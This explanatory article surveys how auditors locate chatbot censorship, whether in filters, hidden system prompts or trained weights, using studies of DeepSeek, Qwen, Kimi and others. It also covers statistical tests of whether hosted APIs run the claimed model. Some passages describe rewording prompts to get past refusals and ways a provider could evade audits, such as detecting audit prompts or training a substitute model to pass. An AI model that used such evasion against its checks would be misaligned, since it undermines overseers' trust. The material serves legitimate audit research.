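# How researchers locate where a chatbot's censorship is implemented

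## Where a restriction can sit in a chatbot

Chatbot censorship blocks, removes or slants a chatbot's answers on particular subjects, usually political ones. A chatbot consists of a large language model and the software a company runs around it. When it won't discuss a subject, the cause may be a filter outside the model, a hidden instruction placed before the user's question, or the model's training. All three can produce the same short apology. Researchers have developed ways to tell them apart, mostly using models from Chinese companies, for which the sensitive subjects are well known.

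A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the maker's involvement. An *open-weight* model has weights that anyone can download. A *hosted service* runs a model on a company's servers. People use it through an app or website, and programs through an interface called an *API*. A *local copy* is an open-weight model running on the auditor's own machine, with no company software around it.

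### From the keyboard to the screen

A company's chat app could block a question, such as one about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, before sending it. TOM-Skype, an older Chinese messaging service, did most of its filtering on the user's own device. This kind of block is easy to spot because no request leaves the device.

The company's servers may run an *input filter*, software outside the model that can block a message before the model answers. A blocked message produces an immediate error or stock sentence, with no search or generated text before it. If the message passes, many chatbots then search the web. The service can also stop the process after this search, in which case the user's device may receive a list of links but no answer. Alternatively, the service could limit which sites the search returns. The model would then answer from fewer pages, and the user would see no sign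 of a block.

Next the company's software assembles the text that the model will process. This text usually begins with a *system prompt*, instructions that the operator places before the user's message and usually hides from the user. If the prompt tells the model to avoid a subject, the model refuses in its own words, so the reply shows little trace of the instruction. Publishing system prompts only partly helps researchers, because a company may not publish every version. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for the Claude chatbot, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, but chats with web search turned on use other versions that it does not publish.

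The model then produces its answer a fragment at a time. If it has been trained to refuse, the refusal arrives in the same way as any other answer and ends normally. An *output filter*, which is also software outside the model, can check the text as it is produced and stop, remove or replace it. Sometimes the user sees a partial answer disappear, which is called a *retraction*. Even when the screen shows only an error, the deleted text may already have reached the user's device, in which case a recording of the network traffic will contain it. Finally, the app can display less than it received.

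Companies outside China use these mechanisms too. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. OpenAI's API can return "content_filter" as the reason an answer ended, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists the same value for output that triggered a filtering policy. DeepSeek lets the caller write the system message, so a program that uses the API can avoid the app's hidden instructions, but a filter can still sit between the API and the model.

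Companies have a reason to add filters to a model they have already trained to refuse. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, points out that trained refusals are unreliable. The same model can answer differently from one attempt to the next, users find wordings that get around the training, and even a harmless question can draw out a forbidden answer. The paper also reports blocks at the input, search and output stages of live services. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep their services from generating content that may harm national security, so these providers have little reason to rely on training alone.

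### What the user gets instead of an answer

A *refusal* is the plainest form of censorship. A *template answer* is a stock reply that stays nearly the same whatever the exact question. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports one from R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked for the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has always been part of China and that reunification will surely come. In *narrative steering*, the model answers the specific question but gives an approved account.

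Counting refusals misses the steering. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score answers from 1 (neutral and factual) to 5 (Communist Party talking points that deny established facts). On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models behaved as follows:

| Model | Released | Outright refusals | Average steering score of the other answers |
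|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 each | 5.00 |

If we counted only refusals, the newest models would look the most open. A single AI judge assigned the scores, and on a related task of sorting into eight categories, AI and human raters agreed only 54 to 57% of the time, so the increase from 4.83 to 5.00 means little. But the same models scored about 1 on comparable questions about Western events, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to inconsistent scoring.

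Some answers fall between refusing and steering. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked four Chinese-developed models for help with political activities and found that some replies deflected, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English. An audit that counted only refusals in English would have missed nearly all of them.

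The form of the censorship is weak evidence of its location. A filter can produce a stock apology, and so can a trained model, as R1 does. Steering narrows the possible locations somewhat, because a filter that can only block or swap text cannot write a new, on-topic answer to every question. The remaining possibilities are the weights, the system prompt and the search results.

### Knowledge that is missing and knowledge that is withheld

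When the weights are responsible, the cause may lie in either of two training stages. The model first trains on very large text collections. If those contained nothing about an event, the model has no information about it and may invent something. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses. A model can learn the facts in the first stage and learn not to give them in the second.

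Asking the same question many times can show that a chatbot's weights hold a fact it usually gets wrong. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but occasionally gave correct ones. They checked the answers against facts from GPT-4.1-mini, a model without those restrictions. A correct and specific answer is good evidence that the weights hold the fact, but many wrong answers do not prove that the fact is absent.

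### Why the location matters

A filter or system prompt affects only the service that uses it. Anthropic, for example, notes that updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to its API. A restriction in the weights, however, is present in every copy of the model. A hospital in Brazil or a software firm in Poland that downloads a censored model also gets the censorship, whether or not any Chinese rule applies there, and so may anyone who builds a new model on top of it. An operator can delete a line from a system prompt in a minute, but removing a restriction from the weights requires retraining the model or editing its internals.

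Liu and colleagues make this argument about the reach of political control, but concede that their own experiments cannot separate the layers, partly because they recorded a refusal whenever a company's content-review system blocked a request. Frank instead excluded 8 of 46 models because their APIs returned too many errors. Both choices are defensible, but Liu and colleagues' method mixes filters with trained behaviour, and Frank's can discard cases in which a filter was at work. Frank suggests that errors from several Qwen APIs are consistent with an extra layer of filtering. An overloaded server would also return errors, so without the error codes this is only a guess.

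### Changing one part at a time

Auditors locate a restriction by changing one component at a time, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the restriction persists. If the app refuses a question, for example, the auditor sends the same words through the API, without the app's system prompt. If the refusal persists, the auditor runs a local copy of the model, which has no company filter either. If the local copy also refuses, the refusal comes from the weights, provided the auditor's own software has not added a system prompt.

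If the refusal disappears along the way, something the auditor removed was probably responsible, though this isn't certain because other things tend to change at the same time. The hosted model may be a newer version than the published one. The local copy may store its weights with fewer digits to save memory (*quantization*), which can change behaviour. The settings that control randomness may also differ.

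Finding one layer of restriction does not rule out another. An input filter hides any restriction that would act after it, because the model never receives the question. Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B outside its official service on 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused only 13. The official web chat for the same model was much stricter, though they give no rate for it. They could not see what caused the difference, so a filter and a system prompt are both possible explanations. The 13 refusals, most of them about Tiananmen, suggest that the model also has a small trained restriction.

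What an auditor can test depends on access:

| Test | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing prompts | Sends paired or repeated questions and compares the answers | An account or an API key |
| Recording traffic | Decrypts the data between browser and service and compares it with the screen | An account, and control of the auditor's own device |
| App against API | Sends the same question by both routes | An account and an API key |
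| Hosted service against local copy | Runs the published weights without company software | Downloadable weights and enough hardware |
| Retraining or internal edits | Alters the weights or the model's internal states, then repeats the questions | Downloadable weights, more computing power and specialist tools |

If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders can still detect a filter from the traces it leaves, but they cannot run the model without the company's surrounding software. Hardware also limits research on open models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and Casademunt and colleagues did most of their work on much smaller models that fit on a single graphics processor. Results from a small model may not hold for the larger one that the public uses.

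### Basic controls

An auditor has to show that a restriction exists before asking where it sits. A model that refuses a question about a protest in Beijing may refuse questions about protests anywhere. Auditors can check for this with a *matched control prompt*, a question with the same form as the sensitive one but about an uncensored subject. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The four Chinese-developed models they tested refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. General caution cannot explain that gap. Frank's pairs are less closely matched, comparing Tiananmen, for instance, with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. The questions have the same form, but the events differ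 in much besides the country, so a difference in the answers is harder to interpret.

Chance is another source of error. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of real conversations in which the same model refused a request once and answered a nearly identical one another time. A single response therefore proves little, whether it is a refusal or an answer. Ablove and colleagues put every query to every service five times. The number of different questions also matters, because with 8 prompts per condition, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 percentage points. With that many prompts, Frank found that Moonshot's Kimi-K2 refused Chinese political questions 88 points more often than their Western counterparts. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE changed from 50 points less censorship of the Chinese questions with 8 prompts to 74 points more with 32.

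As a further control, researchers can put the same questions to other companies' models. Naseh and colleagues call a refusal *global censorship* when the tested model and the comparison models all refuse, as they do with instructions for building weapons. They call it *local censorship* when only the tested model refuses. ("Local" here means specific to one developer and is unrelated to local copies.) An existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects was poorly suited to testing R1 for local censorship, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them, and many were harmful requests in their own right.

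So Naseh and colleagues built a new set of questions. They discarded every candidate that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept the roughly 10,030 that it censored. Because the set contains only questions R1 censored, it cannot be used to estimate how often R1 censors political questions in general. A pattern of censorship specific to one company also does not identify the layer responsible, because a company's filter can be just as specific to that company as its training. Researchers can use the set as a fixed list of questions to ask other models, or R1 in another setting.

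## DeepSeek R1 compared across app, API and local copies

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, both as a chat service and as weights that anyone could download. People soon put the same questions to the app and to local copies on their own computers. R1 is too large for a laptop, so the local copy was usually a different model. The app often refused questions that the local copy answered, but with different models this does not establish that the censorship is in DeepSeek's software rather than in R1 itself.

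### The first tests

On 12 January 2025, before R1 was released, the technology newsletter Interconnected published *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models?*, a response to Mark Zuckerberg's claim that DeepSeek's model denies what happened at Tiananmen Square. The article compared DeepSeek and Qwen models running on a laptop, on each company's official chat site, and on Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France. Each copy was asked whether any politically significant event happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi Jinping is a good president.

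| Model and place | 1989 question | Xi Jinping question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, laptop | Answered | Answered |
| DeepSeek, official chat | Refused | Refused |
| DeepSeek, Nebius | Refused | Answered in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency |
| Qwen, laptop | Answered | Answered |
| Qwen, official chat | Answered | Error message |
| Qwen, Nebius | Answered | Answered |

Interconnected concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud. The Qwen results fit that conclusion, because only Alibaba's own chat failed, and it returned an error message, as a filter (or an overloaded server) would. The DeepSeek results fit less well. The copy that Nebius ran in a European data centre refused the 1989 question, apparently with no DeepSeek software around it, so the refusal probably came from the weights or from something Nebius had added.

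The open answers on the laptop don't contradict this, because the laptop was running DeepSeek-V2, while DeepSeek's chat site was probably already using V3, the successor released in December 2024. The V2 file was also much smaller than the 40 GB Llama 3.3 file the author ran for comparison, so it was probably the "Lite" version. The author spent less than an hour on all this and called for more rigorous work.

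Two weeks later, Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, described asking R1 itself about Tiananmen Square in DeepSeek's app and on its website. R1 began to write an account of the massacre, but the text vanished and was replaced by a stock sentence saying that the subject was beyond its current scope. The same thing happened with a question about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region. Even one such retraction is good evidence of censorship outside the model, because R1 had already written the text that was removed.

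Fortune's local test provides weaker evidence. On a MacBook Pro, an eight-billion-parameter *distilled model*, a smaller model (here Meta's Llama) further trained on R1's outputs, answered both questions. It also gave information about Xi, but declined to say whether he had done any bad things, while answering the same question about Donald Trump. The Trump question serves as a matched control, so the refusal hints at a restriction that the small model picked up in training. But one refused question is weak evidence, and because the model was built on Llama, we can infer little from it about what R1 would do without the app.

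Unlike Fortune, a user of X found that DeepSeek repeated propaganda when run locally, according to *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* by Human Rights in China. We can't weigh this result against Fortune's without knowing which DeepSeek model the user ran.

### What each pattern of refusals suggests

| What the auditor finds | Likely location | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
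| Only the app refuses | The app's filter, system prompt or search step | The API serves a different version of the model |
| App and API refuse, a copy elsewhere answers | A filter or hidden instruction on the company's servers | The other copy is a distilled or older model, or runs with different settings |
| The company's service and an outside host refuse, a laptop copy answers | The weights of the full-size model | The outside host has its own filter, or passes requests on to the company |
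| Every copy refuses, including a full-size local one | The weights | The local software adds a system prompt |
| Every copy refuses, but in different words | More than one layer, such as a filter in the app and a trained refusal underneath | Different system prompts, or ordinary variation in one trained refusal |

Interconnected's 1989 question to DeepSeek belongs in the third row, although its author read it as the second.

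Rewording the question is a less useful test for locating the censorship, because it can get past a trained refusal as well as a filter that looks for certain phrases. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to rephrase requests that Chinese-developed models had refused in English. In preliminary results, the models eventually helped with 74.5% of them.

### A hundred questions to two copies of R1

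Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) made the largest direct comparison of R1 across deployments in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to eight chatbots and models, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. They also asked 100 questions about sensitive US politics as a control.

The researchers had no agreed set of right answers, so they measured how much each model's answers differed from the other models' answers. First, a separate program turned every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers. For each question, they took the average distance between one model's answer and the others, then averaged over all the questions. Second, an AI judge scored each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored.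 For each question, they subtracted the other models' median score from the score of the model being measured, then took the median of those differences. The table gives the judge results on a 10-point scale, with the range across two judges.

| Measure | R1 on DeepSeek's service | R1 on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| China questions, embedding distance | 0.0561 | 0.0286 |
| China questions, judge's deviation | 6 to 7 points | -0.5 to 0 points |
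| US questions, embedding distance | 0.0296 | 0.0274 |
| US questions, judge's deviation | 0 points | 0 points |

On the China questions, the answers from DeepSeek's service were very different from the rest (p ≈ 10⁻²⁸ for the embedding distance), while the Bedrock copy's were about as typical as Claude's. On US politics, the two copies' answers were nearly indistinguishable. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's service treated Chinese subjects differently from the Bedrock copy, though it doesn't show whether the cause was a filter or a hidden instruction. The two copies may also have been different versions, since DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025.

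This result doesn't rule out censorship trained into R1's weights, which other researchers have found. The judge's score is a median, so a copy that censored 40 of the 100 questions could still score zero. Heavy censorship would show up in the average embedding distance, which was ordinary for the Bedrock copy, but a few censored answers could easily go unnoticed.

The method also works on companies outside China. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked 50 questions about Meta and found that the Meta AI chatbot deviated from the other models by 2.5 to 2.75 points. Llama 4 Maverick, a published model from the family behind that chatbot, did not deviate significantly on Bedrock.

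### What else differs between copies

Moving from the app to another copy can change the model as well as the company's software. The easiest mistake is to test a distilled model and call it R1. The full R1 takes up about 671 GB at one byte per parameter, so the versions that fit on a laptop are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and published with "R1" in their names.

These smaller models may or may not inherit the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, describes R1's censorship as carrying over to them. But the company CTGT compared Chinese models with distilled "students" on 152 pairs of prompts, and according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the censorship need not survive. Arbabi and Kerschbaum showed that it can transfer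 directly through training data. They trained a small Llama model on mixtures containing 25% to 100% answers from DeepSeek's hosted R1, and the higher the share of those answers, the further the model strayed on Chinese topics. Training on answers from a filtered service can therefore build the filter's behaviour into the new model's weights.

People who run the full R1 at home often quantize it. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight cuts the size to about 336 GB, but the rounding can change whether a borderline answer is censored.

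The *chat template*, the hidden formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, can also affect refusals. Post-training teaches a model to refuse in conversations that follow one template, so with the wrong one it may answer a question it would normally refuse. Templates can also carry instructions. Qwen2.5's published template, for example, inserts a short system prompt if the user supplies none. Auditors can keep default prompts from skewing the comparison by sending the same system prompt to every copy that accepts one.

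The *temperature* setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Auditors should keep it the same across copies, but some services don't allow this. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers had models from six providers play a guessing game, and the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models rejected or ignored the temperature setting. When one game was repeated with the same settings, the result changed from a win to a loss.

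An outside host can also add its own filter. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to classify 6,675 prompts, many of them requests for malicious code. The service they used returned an "access forbidden" error for 123 prompts on every attempt, while harmless requests went through. An auditor who counted those errors as refusals would have wrongly attributed the host's filtering to the model.

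The same researchers warn that some hosts change the version they serve without notice. Running every copy on the same day reduces the risk, and statistical tests can check whether a host is serving the published weights.

### How many answers are enough

Even with all of this held fixed, two copies may give different results by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed if the choice of copy has no effect.

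Suppose an auditor asks one question five times on the hosted service and five times on a local copy, and gets five refusals from the service and none from the local copy. If the choice of copy had no effect, the refusals would be equally likely to fall on any five of the ten answers, which gives 252 possible arrangements. Only two of these put all the refusals on one side, so a split this extreme would occur by chance with probability 2/252, or about 0.008 (the two-sided p-value).

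If the service refuses three times out of five and the local copy once out of five, there are 210 ways to place the four refusals among the ten answers. Fifty of them put three refusals on the hosted side and one on the local side, and five put all four on the hosted side. Including the equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 110/210, or about 0.52, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. With a single answer from each copy, as in Interconnected's test, p is 1 whatever the answers are.

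Even the p-value of 0.008 shows only that the service treats the exact wording of one question differently. A filter may react to a single phrase and let another question about Tiananmen through. Asking 20 questions five times each doesn't produce 100 independent results, because answers to the same question tend to agree. At a temperature of zero, the five answers may be identical and carry no more information than one.

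For a claim about a topic, the auditor should count questions instead of answers. For each question, the auditor records whether each copy usually refuses, then looks only at the questions on which the copies disagree. If the choice of copy had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. If the copies disagree on five questions and the service is the one that refuses every time, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. With ten such questions, it is about 0.002. The questions need to cover different events and phrasings, and the auditor should choose them before seeing any answers.

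### Newer Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models

In several 2026 comparisons, researchers found filters while testing something else. One of these, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to its Kimi K2.6 model as "high risk". When the researchers sent the identical requests through NanoGPT, a reseller which they say reaches the same Moonshot backend, Kimi K2.6 answered all 20. If they are right about the backend, the filter is at the entry point of Moonshot's public API, not in the model.

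The researchers describe re-sending the 20 questions that Moonshot had rejected, out of nearly 3,000 per model. A filter that blocked 20 questions at random would also let nearly all of them through on a second try, so this test doesn't rule out chance. The subjects of the rejected questions make chance less likely. Twelve concerned two Chinese state-owned companies, and eight of those were about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Two concerned the US fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. The remaining six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing sensitive. Sending all 20 to Moonshot's own API again would be a simple way to check whether the rejections were random.

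The DeepSeek results in the same study also suggest a filter. R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all failed on the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, and each time DeepSeek's API returned an error instead of a written refusal.

Using a reseller does not always avoid the company's filter. Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen3-Max, so resellers have to pass requests on to Alibaba. The financial researchers reached the model through the reseller OpenRouter and saw no refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also used OpenRouter, but asked about Taiwan, and some of its prompts to Qwen3-Max returned errors. The paper interprets these errors as filtering on the server, and notes that a study using only APIs may not fully separate filters from trained behaviour.

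The guessing game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* showed more precisely what sets off a filter. Each prompt contained up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. With 1,024 paragraphs, Moonshot's API refused seven of eight games for its Kimi K3 model, and the Chinese company Z.ai refused every game for its GLM-5.3. The researchers repeatedly halved the set of paragraphs and found three that triggered Moonshot's filter: those about a class of Taiwanese frigates, the purged Chinese intellectual Luo Longji, and the Hong Kong activist Simon Cheng. The paragraph about Cheng also triggered Z.ai's filter. An input filter is the natural explanation, because the game had nothing to do with Chinese politics and the services returned errors instead of answers.

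Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent. It let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. If the twelve attempts were independent, the two passes would both come first only 1 time in 66. Something probably changed in between, and if so, ten quick repeats are not ten independent tests.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's servers with the official published weights on Together, another host. K3 refused 70% of harmless prompts on Moonshot's servers and 4% on Together. The audit covered general safety, not political censorship, but the comparison works the same way. Agarwal attributes the difference to Moonshot's filter, and most of the harmless prompts got empty responses, which supports that view. But K3's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, was on for the Moonshot runs and off for the Together runs. A third set of runs, on Together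 with reasoning on, would show how much of the 66-point gap came from the host and how much from the reasoning setting.

### A survey that kept the deployment fixed

In their September 2026 study of ten models, Liu and colleagues instead varied the questions without changing where each model ran, and kept the provider's default system prompt. This design works well for finding which requests a service refuses, but as they acknowledge, it cannot separate the effects of the serving software from those of the weights.

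They offer two weak clues about the location. First, open-weight models refused 36.8% of requests about China, compared with 22.2% of requests about foreign countries. But that group contained only two small models, one of them Meta's, and the US-developed models also showed a gap (22.9% compared with none). Second, Chinese-developed models deflected more often in Chinese, which the study interprets as a sign that the form of a restriction depends on deployment. But changing the language of a question doesn't change the deployment, and a single trained model could refuse in English and deflect in Chinese.

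Another part of their data gives better evidence of where the censorship is implemented. They gave the Chinese-developed models the same political requests in Chinese, but asked them only to classify how far each request involved organising other people. DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 classified all 432 without a refusal. An input filter triggered by particular words would have blocked many of these prompts too, so such a filter probably does not explain most of the three models' refusals. Training could explain them, as could a filter that judges what the user wants done.

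The fourth model, ByteDance's Doubao, refused 62 of the classification prompts, all about organising political action in China. Either a filter or training could produce that result, and ByteDance keeps Doubao's weights private. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between trained behaviour and outside filtering in closed models "empirically opaque". That description is too pessimistic for filters that leave traces, but Doubao's written refusals contain none. Kimi K2.6 is easier to investigate because its weights are public.

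## Testing whether a hosted service runs the published weights

Comparing a hosted chatbot with a downloaded copy helps to locate censorship only if both run the same weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that safety measurements made through an unverified service may describe a different model from the one named. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentProv* that 11 of the 24 endpoints (each one provider's offer of one model) checked in the reseller study failed an identity test. In one case, a service sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, so an auditor using it as the uncensored comparison would unknowingly have been questioning a Chinese model.

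An auditor who can't inspect the weights on someone else's server can still test the text it returns. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the service draws one of them. The auditor tests whether the API's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted reference copy. If P is the reference copy's distribution and Q is the API's, the null hypothesis is that P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt x and answer y. A test flags the service if its answers would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. A false alarm is a flag on a service that runs the right model, and the test's *power* is the probability that it flags one that runs a different model.

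In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin had each service continue short passages from Wikipedia. They then checked whether its texts differed more from reference texts, generated with the published weights, than texts from the same source differed from each other. In summer 2024, they flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most flagged endpoints. Arbabi and Kerschbaum later used a Bedrock copy of R1 to compare with DeepSeek's service. The earlier tests covered other models, so they aren't evidence that Bedrock altered R1, but they show that even a well-known host needs checking.

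### Ranking each answer against a hundred others

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations, sends each to the API once, and has the reference copy answer each one 100 times with the same settings.
2. The reference copy scores every answer. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), it lists all possible tokens from most to least likely and finds the position of the one actually used. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so a high score means that the answer contains words the reference model would rarely choose.
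3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the API's answer. If 73 score lower and none tie, the rank is 0.73. If there are ties, a random number decides how many of them count as lower.
4. The auditor checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the reference model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to take any position among the 101 draws, so the ranks should be spread evenly. If the API runs a different model, its answers will tend to contain words that the reference model finds unlikely, and the ranks will bunch near 1. A lower temperature makes them bunch near 101 instead.

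The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. The auditor sorts the n ranks from smallest to largest, calls the i-th one r₍ᵢ₎, and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The first term in the square brackets is where the i-th rank would fall if the ranks were evenly spread. With four prompts, these positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks equal to these values give the minimum, ω² = 1/48, or about 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61. A value that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the ranks were uniform, so the test would flag the service.

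The test detects hidden system prompts well but is weaker at detecting quantization. Zhu and colleagues used prompts designed to remove a model's safety restrictions for varying shares of the answers, then averaged the test's statistical power over all shares from 0 to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for these prompts, 0.39 to 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8 bits, which is little better than the 5% false-alarm rate. Among commercial hosts, the test flagged Nebius's copy of a small Llama model in 96% of trials. Interconnected also used Nebius in its early DeepSeek comparison, but with different models.

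### Allowing for honest differences

This test can flag a service that runs the published weights if the provider adds a system message. Wang and colleagues ran five small models locally with each of three system messages and compared them with the same models run without one. The weights were identical, so every flag was a false alarm about the model's identity. The rank test raised 8 false alarms in 15 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' test raised 10. For three of the five models, a system message containing only a single space triggered Gao and colleagues' test.

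Honest providers choose their own temperature, penalties for repeated words, and default system prompt, usually without documenting them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test, *API-TAIL*, that tolerates these differences. It checks the hypothesis that the answers match the claimed model under any of a set of legitimate configurations, rather than one reference distribution. Statisticians call this kind of hypothesis a *composite null hypothesis*.

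The method relies on a difference between legitimate changes in settings, such as a higher temperature, and partial substitution, in which a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. A higher temperature makes answers across the whole batch slightly less likely under the claimed model, while substitution adds individual answers that are unlikely under that model at any temperature.

API-TAIL first runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model. At each token it calculates the surprisal, s = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. It then compares the total with what the model would produce on average:

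z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here H is the expected surprisal at each token and σ² is its variance. A typical answer has a z near 0. The method then finds the single temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the sum of the whole batch's z scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still have a z above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

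To decide how many such answers are too many, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, including different temperatures, a default system prompt, repetition penalties and quantized weights. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest audits did not exceed, and they used the largest of these counts as the threshold. With 200 requests, the thresholds were 5 to 8 answers.

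Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it and from several possible substitute models. Their test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on all 26 endpoints. With 200 requests and 10% of answers from a substitute, its power (the probability of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. On short answers, the two older tests had no power against 10% substitution once they were recalibrated to tolerate the same honest configurations.

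The 26 endpoints were labeled "honest" based on their documentation and a short check that they applied the temperature setting. Nobody inspected their servers, so some could have been substituting models without the test detecting it. The substitution was also simulated, by mixing a substitute's API answers with answers from a local copy of the claimed model.

All three settings with lower power involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the claimed models. In one, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. This is a serious weakness for censorship research, where the hosted model may well be a slightly different release from the downloaded one. A company that updates its model would normally replace it for every request, but the experiments substituted at most 25% of requests. Complete replacement might be easier to detect, but the temperature adjustment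 could hide part of a change that affects every answer.

### How a provider could defeat the tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a provider could avoid detection. The simplest way is to serve a quantized version of the advertised model. They trained classifiers to tell full-precision models' text from that of 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing.

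A provider can also switch between models at random from one request to the next. When an 8-bit quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. API-TAIL was designed to detect this kind of mixing, but it treats 8-bit weights as legitimate, so it probably would not catch this case.

A provider that can recognise an audit can send the auditor's prompts to the genuine model and other users' prompts to a cheaper substitute. Fixed benchmark questions and repeated prompts make an audit easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by sending ordinary user questions once each, but they did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works. A provider could also train the substitute to pass the audit. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one on 48 test tasks, and it passed on those tasks but failed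 on 12 new ones. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some of their prompts private.

Finally, the provider can withhold information such as the temperature or token probabilities. Cai and colleagues suggest that providers run models in *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that can certify which code and weights they are running. In their trial, this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. But the provider has to agree to it, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) that verifying the computation does not by itself protect the answer from later changes. An output filter could still alter the answer after the model generates it.

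### What a passed test says about censorship

Zhu and colleagues describe a provider that mixes models with the formula

Q(y|x) = (1 − q(x)) P(y|x) + q(x) A(y|x)

where A is the alternative model and q(x) is the probability of using it for prompt x. The same formula can describe a censorship filter. A is then the filter's stock message, and q(x) is near 1 for a question about Tiananmen and zero for a question about cooking. On cooking questions Q equals P exactly, so no test can detect the filter, however many answers the auditor collects. Even if a few sensitive questions got into an API-TAIL audit, a filter that replaced five of the 200 answers couldn't cause a flag by itself, because the lowest threshold requires six.

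The effects of retraining are harder to confine to one subject. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change on Wikipedia passages after one pass through the training data. Researchers using neutral prompts therefore have a reasonable chance of detecting that a company has retrained its hosted model to censor more, though they could miss a small enough change.

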